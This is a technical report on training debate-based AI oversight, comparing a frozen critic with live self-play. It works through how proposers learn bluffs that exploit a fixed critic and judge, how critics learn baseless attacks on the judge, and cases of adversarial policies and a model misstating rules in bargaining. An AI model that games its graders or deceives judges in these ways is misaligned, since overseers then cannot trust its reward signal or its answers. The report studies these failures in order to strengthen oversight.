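# Training AI debaters against frozen opponents versus live self-play

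## The debate game and the choice of opponent

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that a human supervisor cannot answer or check without help. Two models argue about an answer before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and the verdict becomes the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Anyone who uses it has to decide whether the second model should be a fixed opponent or keep learning alongside the first. That choice affects the cost and stability of training, as well as what the training rewards.

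In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents have picked out the line of argument that decides the question, so the judge does not have to consider everything about both places. Similarly, a Go novice cannot tell whether a superhuman program's move is good, but can count the score once two strong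 players have finished the game.

The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

Two finished models can also debate to help a person decide, with no training involved. Irving and colleagues had self-play in mind, in which a model competes against itself and the results change its weights. Once training is over, the model can answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the same arrangement in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about experiments at Google DeepMind. At deployment, they keep only the first debater's opening response, because the purpose of the arguing is to make the reward accurate. The success of a training run therefore depends on the quality of the opening answers, and training can succeed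 even when the debates are full of silly arguments.

### One training step

In the paper behind that post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a model with this procedure on competition-style mathematics problems. The model first acts as the proposer, which gives an answer and defends it. It reasons in a hidden scratchpad and then writes a visible solution ending in a final answer. With a different prompt, the same model then acts as the critic, which argues against the proposer's answer. The critic sees the problem and the visible solution and writes a critique with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In a longer variant, the proposer then writes a rebuttal.

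A weaker language model, serving as judge, reads the problem and the whole visible exchange and rules for the proposer if it judges the final answer correct. The researchers sample this verdict eight times. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r, so if six of eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because these rewards always sum to one, the game is constant-sum and has the same equilibria as the equivalent zero-sum game. The researchers also penalise overlong critiques and badly formatted output.

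In the last stage, the weight update, the training procedure picks one turn at random from each debate, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several alternative versions of that turn. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-rewarded versions more likely. With one solution and one critique per debate, roughly half of each batch trains the model as proposer and half as critic, and both halves change the same weights. Kenton and colleagues use the correct answers to the problems only afterwards, to measure whether the proposer is getting more problems right.

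This setup becomes training against a frozen opponent if a model with fixed weights writes the critiques and only the proposer's turns produce updates.

### Who chooses what to defend

Debate experiments differ in whether the debaters pick their own positions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used multiple-choice questions about long texts. According to Kenton and colleagues, this design assigned a debater the wrong answer half the time. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement. However, because the debater does not choose its answers, they cannot improve, so the natural measure is how often the judge reaches the right verdict.

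Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues stress that agents in the real method may defend any answer, including the same one as their opponent. In their own small experiment with images of handwritten digits, however, they fixed one agent as honest and one as a liar, reasoning that if the honest agent beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy. The propose-and-critique format of the Google DeepMind work assigns a side only to the critic. The proposer chooses its answer freely, while the critic is rewarded for getting that answer rejected, even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and consider the protocol to be working correctly when the critic lies, because they care only about the proposer's first turn.

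In propose-and-critique debate, the proposer chooses which solution to defend, so it is never forced to lie, but the critic must argue against that solution even when it is correct. The two roles also require different skills. A frozen critic stops improving at finding faults in a solution and explaining them clearly to the judge. Debaters choose their own answers only in this format and the original one, so whether a debater learns to be right is mainly a question about these two formats.

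### The range of opponents

The opponent furthest removed from the learning model is a separate model that is never trained and only follows a prompt. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) compared a prompted critic of this kind with an optimised critic. A prompted opponent can be stronger or weaker than the learner, and its strength does not depend on the learner's progress.

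A frozen opponent closer to the learner is the starting checkpoint, a saved copy of the learner's weights from before debate training began. The two sides start out equally capable, but only the learner's weights change during training.

The trainer can also replace the copy every K steps with a newer snapshot. If K is as long as the whole run, the opponent is the starting checkpoint, and if K is one, the opponent is the current model. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) uses a similar schedule. In its version of debate, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator with separate weights assigns each a probability. Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover only at every fifth, so the estimator trained for several iterations at a time while the prover stayed fixed.

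An opponent pool holds several snapshots and draws from them during training, so that the learner has to cope with old styles of play as well as the latest. More elaborate methods, such as the family of algorithms described in *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), build the pool by repeatedly training a new policy against a calculated mixture of the existing ones and then adding it. Live self-play is at the far end of the range, where the opponent is the current model and both roles keep learning.

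Whose turns the model is trained on matters as well as the age of the opponent's weights. Suppose a team refreshes the critic every hundred steps but computes updates only from the proposer's turns. The critic's weights will change, but the training never rewards good criticism, so any improvement in the critic is a side effect of getting better at mathematics. Such a run looks like self-play but is closer to training against a prompted critic. A description like "the opponent is a recent copy" doesn't specify whether the critic's turns were trained on, which is worth checking in any report of a training run.

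"Frozen" here refers to the opposing debater, not the judge. Kenton and colleagues never update their judge, although both of their debaters learn throughout. Irving and colleagues also held their judge fixed. They argued that training the judge together with the debaters would be a particularly bad test because it assumes access to the truth during the game, which debate is meant to do without.

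### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Three terms from game theory describe the difference between these opponents precisely. Let A be the proposer's policy, the rule by which it answers and argues across all questions, and let B be the critic's policy. Let u(A, B) be the proposer's expected reward when it uses A and the critic uses B. The critic's expected reward is then 1 − u(A, B).

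A best response is the policy that scores highest against one given opponent:

BR(B) = the policy A that maximises u(A, B)

An equilibrium is a pair of policies, here A₀ and B₀, from which neither player gains by changing alone:

u(A, B₀) ≤ u(A₀, B₀) ≤ u(A₀, B), for every A and every B

The reward in the middle, u(A₀, B₀), is the value of the game, v. Exploitability is how far a policy falls below that value when it meets the opponent that is worst for it:

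exploitability(A) = v − the minimum of u(A, B) over all B

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability for each player separately, as this report does. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) instead sums the two players' exploitabilities to get a single measure for the pair of strategies, which is zero if and only if the pair is an equilibrium.

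Suppose the proposer can write careful solutions or confident shortcuts, and the critic can be lenient or check each step. The entries are invented values for the proposer's expected reward.

| | Lenient critic | Checking critic |
|---|---|---|
| Careful solutions | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Confident shortcuts | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The proposer's best response to the lenient critic is to write confident shortcuts. At equilibrium, the proposer writes careful solutions and the critic checks them, which gives the proposer a value of 0.7. Neither side gains by switching, because shortcuts would lower the proposer's value to 0.2 and a lenient critic would raise it to 0.8. Shortcuts therefore have an exploitability of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and careful solutions have none. A proposer that trains only against the lenient critic will settle on shortcuts and show a higher win rate than the equilibrium proposer gets against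 either critic.

### What the guarantees assume

The theoretical case for debate concerns optimal play. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems solvable with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, one can choose a fast judge such that optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. In a debate of two moves, the proposer's answer x to a question q should win if the judge H accepts it after every possible reply y:

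there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

The words "for every y" do the work. Put a frozen critic b in the opponent's seat and the condition shrinks to

there is an x such that H(q, x, b(q, x)) = 1

When the critic is frozen, only one reply counts, the one b gives. The judge and critic together act as a single fixed grader, perhaps a much better one than the judge alone, and the proposer is trained against it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

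Later theory keeps the requirement in other forms. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a debater arguing for a true statement has a strategy that runs in bounded time and secures at least a set expected payoff whatever the opponent does. The paper takes this guarantee as a justification for self-play training. The guarantee also applies against a frozen opponent, but a dishonest strategy may still score higher than the honest one against that particular opponent, as the shortcuts do in the table.

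Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads the answering model to be correct on almost all questions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what a developer would have to show before relying on such a protocol. The first of their four key claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could raise its expected payoff by adopting a different policy. They do not think anyone can make a strong argument for this claim yet. One check they suggest is to keep training the critic against a frozen proposer and see whether the proposer's reward falls significantly. They intend it to catch a proposer that has deliberately avoided high-reward strategies, but the procedure is also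 a search for the minimum in the formula for exploitability. A large fall would expose a weakness in the proposer, but a small one would not rule a weakness out, because the critic may have been poorly trained.

The choice of opponent determines whether training aims at the condition that the guarantees depend on. With a fixed critic, the best response to that critic earns the highest reward, and nothing in the training limits how exploitable that response is. When both debaters learn, each has an incentive to change its strategy as long as it can find an improvement, so training can settle only where neither finds one. That point is closer to an equilibrium, though it may be only a local one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say informally that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs are trying as hard as they can to win. Irving and colleagues add that the two sides should be roughly matched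 in strength, since a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They cite this as an advantage of self-play, where shared weights keep the debaters matched.

Training that aims for equilibrium may not reach it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably, and they worried that agents might cycle between honesty and lying. They also granted that no practical system can play optimally, so the method relies on approximately optimal play being honest too. They hoped it would be, but called this hope far from a solid argument. The equilibrium also depends on the judge used in the game. If that judge makes systematic errors, the strongest critic may be the one that exploits them, and a proposer with zero exploitability has then learned to satisfy a flawed judge under attack.

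A frozen critic could still be useful. Arcadia Alignment describe the ideal proposer as one that gives the answer which survives the strongest critique. A fixed critic that already catches most of the errors the proposer is likely to make could push it towards the same answers, with less compute and without an opponent that keeps changing. Published experiments have given conflicting results on whether the opponent needs training at all. In any such run, the debater may have learned to be right or only to beat the opponent it trained against. Researchers can tell which by measuring proposal accuracy, the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, but only on problems where they already know the answers. The debater's win rate against that opponent is not enough, because correct solutions and bluffs that fool the opponent both raise it.

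## What a debater learns from an opponent that never changes

Suppose the critic is frozen and only the proposer learns. As before, b is the frozen critic and H(q, x, y) is the judge's verdict on answer x to question q after critique y, except that H is now a score between 0 and 1, such as a share of votes. Training looks for the proposer policy A that maximises

u(A, b) = the average of H(q, x, y), with q from the training questions, x from A and y from b

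The critic's policy stays the same however A changes, so one can average over its critiques first:

R(q, x) = the average of H(q, x, y) over the critiques y that b writes about x

The objective is now the average of R over questions and answers, where R is the fixed grader described earlier, which combines the critic and the judge. Both are now part of the environment. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the same reduction to test game-playing agents. They freeze an agent, train a second one against it with standard reinforcement learning, and use the second agent's score to estimate how exploitable the first is. Debate training against a frozen critic follows the same procedure, except that the developer wants to keep the exploiting agent.

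### When a wrong answer pays

Take a wrong answer with one flaw. Let d be the probability that the frozen critic points the flaw out. The judge accepts the answer with probability l if the critic has pointed it out and with a higher probability h if not. The expected reward is

R(wrong) = d × l + (1 − d) × h

If the judge accepts a correct answer to the same question with probability c, the wrong answer earns more whenever

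d < (h − c) / (h − l)

For this to happen, h has to be larger than c, which means that the judge, left to itself, finds the flawed answer more convincing than the correct one. A judge that notices the flaw unaided has a low h, and then it doesn't matter what the critic misses. The critic also has to miss the flaw often enough. A wrong answer therefore wins when it gets past both of them. (The comparison assumes that the proposer can produce the correct answer. On questions that are too hard for it, the reward only selects among wrong answers.)

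*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a matching pattern in debates without training. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts on three of five pairings of models and tasks and made no difference on the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked its claims.

### An invented example

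All the numbers in this example are invented. The proposer can give a correct answer, a wrong answer with flaw A (say, a dropped case in a proof) or a wrong answer with flaw B (an arithmetic slip). The critic can check for only one of the two flaws. The judge accepts the correct answer with probability 0.7 whatever the critic does. It accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.2 if the critic checked for its flaw and 0.9 if not. The entries are the proposer's expected reward.

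| | Critic checks for A | Critic checks for B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong answer, flaw A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer, flaw B | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Suppose the frozen critic always checks for flaw A. Flaw A earns the proposer 0.2, the correct answer 0.7 and flaw B 0.9, so the proposer's best response is flaw B, making arithmetic slips. If the proposer starts out answering correctly, its reward will rise from 0.7 to 0.9 during training while its proposal accuracy falls to zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which average reward likewise rises while correctness falls for models that learn from a fixed, imperfect automatic checker.

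The value of this game is 0.7. The proposer can guarantee a score of 0.7 by answering correctly. A critic that chooses between the two checks with equal probability can prevent it from scoring higher, because either kind of wrong answer then scores only 0.55 on average. The flaw-B strategy scores 0.2 against its worst opponent, a critic that checks for B, so its exploitability is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

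### When freezing is harmless

Now let the frozen critic check for A with probability p and for B otherwise. It still never learns. The proposer's options are worth

correct answer: 0.7

flaw A: 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.7p

flaw B: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

Flaw A is worse than the correct answer when p is above 2/7, and flaw B is worse when p is below 5/7. Between those two values, the correct answer is the best response, so a proposer that trains against this unchanging critic learns to give the correct answer. It also ends up with zero exploitability, even though the training didn't aim for an equilibrium. A critic that had trained for weeks and settled on always checking for A would be a worse opponent than this one. Learning improves a critic only to the extent that it widens the range of flaws it checks for or shifts its checks toward the errors the proposer makes.

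The critic's scores can be quite inaccurate without doing harm. At p = 1/2 the judge still accepts wrong answers 55% of the time, but the correct answer ranks first, and training follows the ranking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested a similar case by training a model with 4 billion parameters against seven deliberately degraded verifiers, while an exact verifier separately scored every output. Degraded verifiers that preserved the ranking, including a language-model judge, did no harm. A verifier that gave too much credit to insufficient explanations lowered the model's true reward in every replication run, though not always significantly. The experiment covers only one small model size and one training recipe, and it doesn't include a critic. But a frozen critic and judge amount to a fixed verifier, so the result should carry over at least roughly.

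With these payoffs, the critic has to check for each kind of flaw at least 2/7 of the time to keep wrong answers from earning more than the correct one, so a critic that makes one check per debate can cover at most three kinds. With four, its best policy is to check for each a quarter of the time, and wrong answers then earn 0.9 − 0.7/4 = 0.725, slightly more than the correct answer. Training the critic would not fix this. It would need room to raise several flaws in one critique, which conflicts with the word limits that Kenton and colleagues imposed to stop their critic from exploiting the judge. They acknowledge that the limits keep the critic from saying enough.

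The condition also has to hold on each question. A critic that always checks for A on geometry problems and always checks for B on algebra problems may have p = 1/2 on average, but a proposer that learns the pattern can still earn 0.9 every time.

Language models are prone to this kind of predictability. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to differ, so a predictable player loses. When Gemma 4, an open-weight model, reasoned before answering in the symmetric version, it picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. It chose each action half the time overall only because Foster varied the order. When the prompt stated the probabilities to use, access to a random-number tool cut Gemma 4's average error from 17.6 percentage points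 to 0.9. In the harder versions of the game, where it had to decide for itself whether to randomise, it used the tool in only 7% of decisions. To get broad coverage from a frozen critic, a trainer would probably do better to draw the check at random in the training code and write it into the critic's prompt than to ask the critic to vary its approach.

Another remedy, which comes from poker research, is to freeze the critic in only some of the debates. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), Johanson and colleagues showed in 2007 that counter-strategies built against one poker opponent performed poorly against others, and they proposed the restricted Nash response as a fix. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines this as a strategy for which the learner assumes that its opponent plays a known fixed strategy with some probability s and otherwise plays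 a best response to the learner. Suppose the fixed critic in the invented game always checks for A. A proposer that commits to flaw B then earns 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s), which exceeds 0.7 only if s is above 5/7. The narrow critic could therefore appear in up to five of every seven debates without giving the proposer a reason to prefer wrong answers, provided that the critic in the other two targets the proposer's current strategy.

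### Shared blind spots

The example treats the judge's behaviour as given once the critic has missed a flaw. In practice, the judge may miss the same flaws as the critic. Suppose each overlooks a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If their misses were independent, the error would get past both 4% of the time. If they overlook exactly the same cases, it gets past both 20% of the time, and the critic catches nothing the judge would have missed.

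Research on language models suggests that the truth lies between these extremes, and not reliably near the more favourable one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, which inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same provider or family. That would favour choosing a critic and judge from different companies. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found an unhelpful trend, with more capable models making more similar mistakes.

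Errors that a frozen critic misses are a particular worry when the critic is the proposer's own starting checkpoint. Because both come from the same weights, the critic probably misses many of the errors that the proposer fails to notice. The proposer doesn't have to discover these errors during training, since they are in its answers from the first step. The reward then makes them more frequent wherever the judge favors answers that contain them.

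### What a frozen critic offers in return

The main benefit of a frozen critic is a stationary reward. An answer that scores 0.6 on average at the start of the run still scores 0.6 at the end, so a rise in the reward curve means the proposer got better at this particular game. When the critic is learning too, a flat curve can mean that both sides are improving or that neither is.

A stationary problem is also easier to solve. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned to play the bluffing game liar's poker through self-play against its own changing policy. To measure how exploitable Solly was, the researchers then trained new agents against a fixed checkpoint of it, and a compact network was enough.

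Freezing the critic reduces the compute needed for debate training mostly because the whole run goes to training the proposer. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep their two-player training stable. They give this and the proposer's smaller share of each batch as reasons why debate took longer than the single-player baseline to reach its peak accuracy. With a frozen critic, the proposer gets the full batch and can probably train at a higher learning rate. The critic still uses some compute because it has to write a new critique for every new answer.

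A frozen critic also cannot compete with the proposer by learning new ways to exploit the judge. Its critiques may be flawed from the start, but they will not become longer during training to win on length alone, as the learning critic's did in Kenton and colleagues' early runs without word limits. The proposer can still learn tricks that work on the judge, so freezing the critic removes only one of the two sources of judge hacking.

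### How the learning signal fades

A fixed opponent can teach only as long as the learner sometimes loses to it. Many current methods for training language models sample several attempts at the same task and compare them. In the version that Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use for bargaining games, the advantage of attempt k in a group of K is

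advantage of k = reward of k − the mean reward of the other K − 1 attempts

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all K attempts in a group win, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. With eight attempts per group, each scored as a win or a loss, fewer than 1% of groups are all wins or all losses at a win rate of 50%. At a win rate of 90%, about 43% of groups are all wins, and at 99%, about 92% are. Averaging several judge votes slows this loss of training signal, because two winning answers can still receive different numbers of votes, but it does not prevent it.

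*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to weigh rival solutions. It handles uniform groups by sampling extra prompts and dropping those where every advantage is zero. This saves computation but does not help once the proposer beats the critic on nearly every question.

How accurate a debater is when the training signal runs out is partly luck. If correct answers and bluffs both win every time, they earn the same reward, and further training won't turn the bluffs into correct answers. The obvious response is to bring in a stronger opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, where they trained programs to beat KataGo, a very strong Go program. They started against an early, weaker checkpoint and moved to a harder version whenever the win rate passed a threshold. They were addressing the opposite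 problem, since a beginner that loses almost every game has as little to learn from as a champion that wins them all.

### Evidence from games

The clearest demonstration of what training against a fixed opponent can produce comes from simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took humanoid robots that other researchers had trained through self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, and froze their weights. They then trained a new agent, the adversary, against each of these victims for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary could observe how the victim acted but had no access to its weights. It received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing.

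In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the sight of this made the runner stumble. Gleave and colleagues confirmed the cause by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary had learned which body positions this runner could not cope with, and had no general skill at blocking.

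Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the adversary's posture worked because training had fitted it to the victim, not just because it was strange. The attack had limits. In sumo wrestling, where an agent loses if it falls over, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse with four-legged robots, whose bodies give an adversary fewer joint positions to manipulate. Debate seems closer to the cases where the attack worked well, because the proposer chooses every word of the solution that the critic reads.

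Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against its adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. When they froze the improved runner and repeated the attack, a new adversary won at least as often as the old one had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. Each round of training had fixed the weaknesses that the runner's current opponent exploited but left others.

Later work found the same weakness in much stronger systems. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary, which loses to amateurs, wins by luring KataGo into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture. KataGo's developer added positions of this type to its training, and the updated program never lost to the original adversary.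 Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then continued training that adversary against the updated program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variation on the same trick. They tried two other defences, and new adversaries beat both. Cooperative policies can have the same weakness. In a version of the kitchen game Overcooked, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a partner that cut a fixed policy's reward from 240 to 4.6, partly by exploiting its reliance on both cooks walking round each other clockwise.

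These games have no judge. A blocker can win under the rules by lying on the floor, whereas a bluffing proposer has to get past the judge as well as the critic. The experiments therefore support only the half of the mechanism in which reinforcement learning finds and uses a fixed opponent's blind spots. They also show that self-play can leave blind spots, because the robots and KataGo had both been trained through self-play.

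Piche and colleagues observed the same thing with language. In their game, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand. The players exchange messages before proposing a split. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take more than its share, partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and the larger model accepted this.

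They also froze a second opponent, trained to cooperate with cooperative players and retaliate against greedy ones. New agents that trained against it failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate, because cooperation was the best response. Bargaining is not a zero-sum game, so the parallel with debate is loose. Both opponents were frozen, but agents learned opposite lessons from them because GPT-OSS-120B let a false claim about the rules pass, while greed against the retaliating opponent lost more than it gained.

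## What happens when both debaters learn at once

When the critic also learns, the critic and judge no longer form a fixed grader. A flawed answer that earns a high reward early in the run may earn less later, once the critic has learned to point out the flaw. Live self-play relies on this effect to push the proposer towards correct answers. It also has problems that training against a frozen critic doesn't. The two sides can cycle through strategies without improving, and the critic can learn to mislead the judge.

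### The self-play update

In the training step described earlier, the current model writes both the solutions and the critiques, and the judge's votes reward one role at the other's expense. The training procedure compares each reward with a baseline, which is an estimate of the usual reward for such a turn. It then makes turns that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

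Each role needs its own baseline. Suppose the proposer wins 70% of the judge's votes on average. The two rewards always sum to one, so the average over both roles is 0.5. Now take a debate that gives the proposer 0.6 and the critic 0.4. Measured against 0.5, the solution counts as a success and the critique as a failure, although the solution did worse than usual and the critique did better. Separate baselines correct this:

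advantage of the solution = 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1

advantage of the critique = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. As a baseline, they kept a separate running average of the rewards for each role in each game, a technique they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. Without the separate averages, their models' reasoning traces became increasingly empty, and the models stopped reasoning after about 200 steps. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses the same technique and describes the updates from a shared baseline as biased. Strictly speaking, a constant baseline only makes the updates noisier and leaves their average unchanged, but the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw suggests that this noise can still be harmful.

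A careless implementation of self-play can lose the training signal from the game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a trainer who scores the same output as both players' move and compares the two scores within one group. The output's advantage in one role is then the negative of its advantage in the other, so the game contributes nothing to the update. Propose-and-critique debate avoids this because a solution is never also scored as a critique. The original format, in which both debaters answer the same question, could have this problem if the trainer used one answer for both debaters.

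The two roles can share weights or have separate ones. Liu and colleagues point out that when the roles share weights, a model that improves in one role also faces a stronger opponent in the other. Kenton and colleagues, whose debaters share weights, note that sharing may cause the roles to interfere with each other's learning, but that separate weights would double the memory needed.

Trainers can also update both debaters simultaneously, as Kenton and colleagues did, or alternate, training one role for a number of steps while the other stays fixed and then swapping. Each alternating phase is a short run against a frozen opponent, so a longer phase brings the learner closer to a full best response.

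### Why an exploit stops paying

In the invented game with flaws A and B, a frozen critic that always checks for A lets the proposer earn 0.9 with flaw B, while the critic earns only 0.1. If the critic is learning, any critique that happens to check for B earns 0.8, so the next update makes such critiques more likely. Once the critic checks for B in more than 2/7 of debates, flaw B earns less than 0.7 on average, and the proposer does better by answering correctly.

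The critic can only learn this if it sometimes produces the right critique by chance, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already samples. The judge also has to accept the critique. Kenton and colleagues tested recognising errors and convincing the judge separately, by freezing the proposer and training a critic with access to the correct answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, progress was slow, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. A critic may therefore recognise a flaw long before it can get the judge to mark the proposer down for it.

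A correct answer contains no error for the critic to find. If the critic can win only by pointing out real errors, and can learn to counter every exploit the proposer finds, then only correct answers keep earning a high reward.

### Cycling between exploits

Even if the critic counters every exploit, the proposer may keep moving from one wrong answer to another. Suppose the debaters take turns, each switching completely to the best response to the other's last move. The critic starts by checking for flaw A, so the proposer switches to flaw B and earns a reward of 0.9. The critic then checks for B, which cuts the proposer's reward to 0.2. The proposer switches to A, the critic goes back to checking for A, and the cycle repeats.

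The proposer never gives the correct answer, although doing so is its equilibrium strategy. When the critic makes only one kind of check, some flawed answer always earns a reward of 0.9, while the correct answer earns only 0.7. The proposer averages 0.55 over the whole loop, so it would have earned more by always answering correctly. A smoothed reward curve would be flat at 0.55 and would not show that proposal accuracy was zero.

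Small simultaneous updates need not cycle in this game. The rewards for flaw A and flaw B average 0.55 no matter how the critic divides its checks, so the correct answer always earns 0.15 more than that average. One flaw can still earn more than the correct answer for a while, but the critic checks for that flaw more often as it becomes more common. If the proposer shifts gradually towards the options that have earned the most so far, the 0.15 advantage adds up and the proposer ends up answering correctly.

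Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, worked out when gradual learning settles down. In the family of methods they studied, called follow the regularised leader, each player keeps a running total y of what each of its options would have earned so far. At time t it plays

x(t) = the mix x that maximises (total earnings of x under y(t)) − h(x)

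where h is a penalty that stops the player from putting everything on the current leader. The family includes multiplicative weights, a standard method in which successful options gain probability exponentially, and a version of gradient descent.

The main theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, in which both players use every option with some probability. If both players learn by these methods, then from almost every starting point play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often, so it never settles. The proof uses the fact that the learning process preserves volume, which means a set of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. The process also keeps a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium constant, so play can neither approach the equilibrium nor move away from it.

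In matching pennies, the standard illustration, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each side half the time. This equilibrium is interior, so two gradual learners circle it forever. The game with flaws A and B has no interior equilibrium, because the proposer uses only the correct answer at equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that play in such games converges to the options that the equilibria use. The proposer therefore comes to answer correctly, while the critic keeps mixing its two checks, which now earn it the same 0.3.

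The result changes on questions that the proposer cannot answer correctly. The proposer can then choose only between flaw A and flaw B, so the game becomes a version of matching pennies, and even gradual learners cycle between the two. This doesn't lower accuracy on those questions, since the proposer had no correct answer to give, but it keeps changing weights that the model also uses for other questions. Self-play is therefore probably riskier when the training set contains many such questions.

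These theorems assume continuous time, exact payoffs and a short list of options, none of which holds in language-model training. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the recurrence result to games with hidden information. It also shows that adding a reward term that depends on the player's current policy dampens the cycles, so that play reaches equilibrium. In the zero-sum games that Mertikopoulos and colleagues discuss, the average of play over time also converges to equilibrium, which is one reason to train against past opponents as well as the current one.

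Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling in their debate runs by matching proposers and critics from checkpoints slightly apart in training. In a persistent cycle, new proposers would keep beating slightly older critics, and new critics would keep beating slightly older proposers. They found consistent gains over older opponents up to about 40% of the run for the proposer and 25% for the critic, but the pattern then faded and they saw no clear cycling.

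### When the critic attacks the judge

So far the critic could only check for flaws, but a learning critic will pick up any other behaviour that wins votes. Suppose it can also make a forceful but baseless attack. The damage depends on the judge, so the last two columns below show the proposer's expected reward under two possible judges. Each version of the game includes only one of those columns.

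| | Critic checks for A | Critic checks for B | Baseless attack, credulous judge | Baseless attack, partly resistant judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, flaw A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, flaw B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With either judge, the critic's incentive to attack grows as the proposer improves. Against a proposer that always answers correctly, the critic gets 0.3 for an honest check and 0.7 for a baseless attack.

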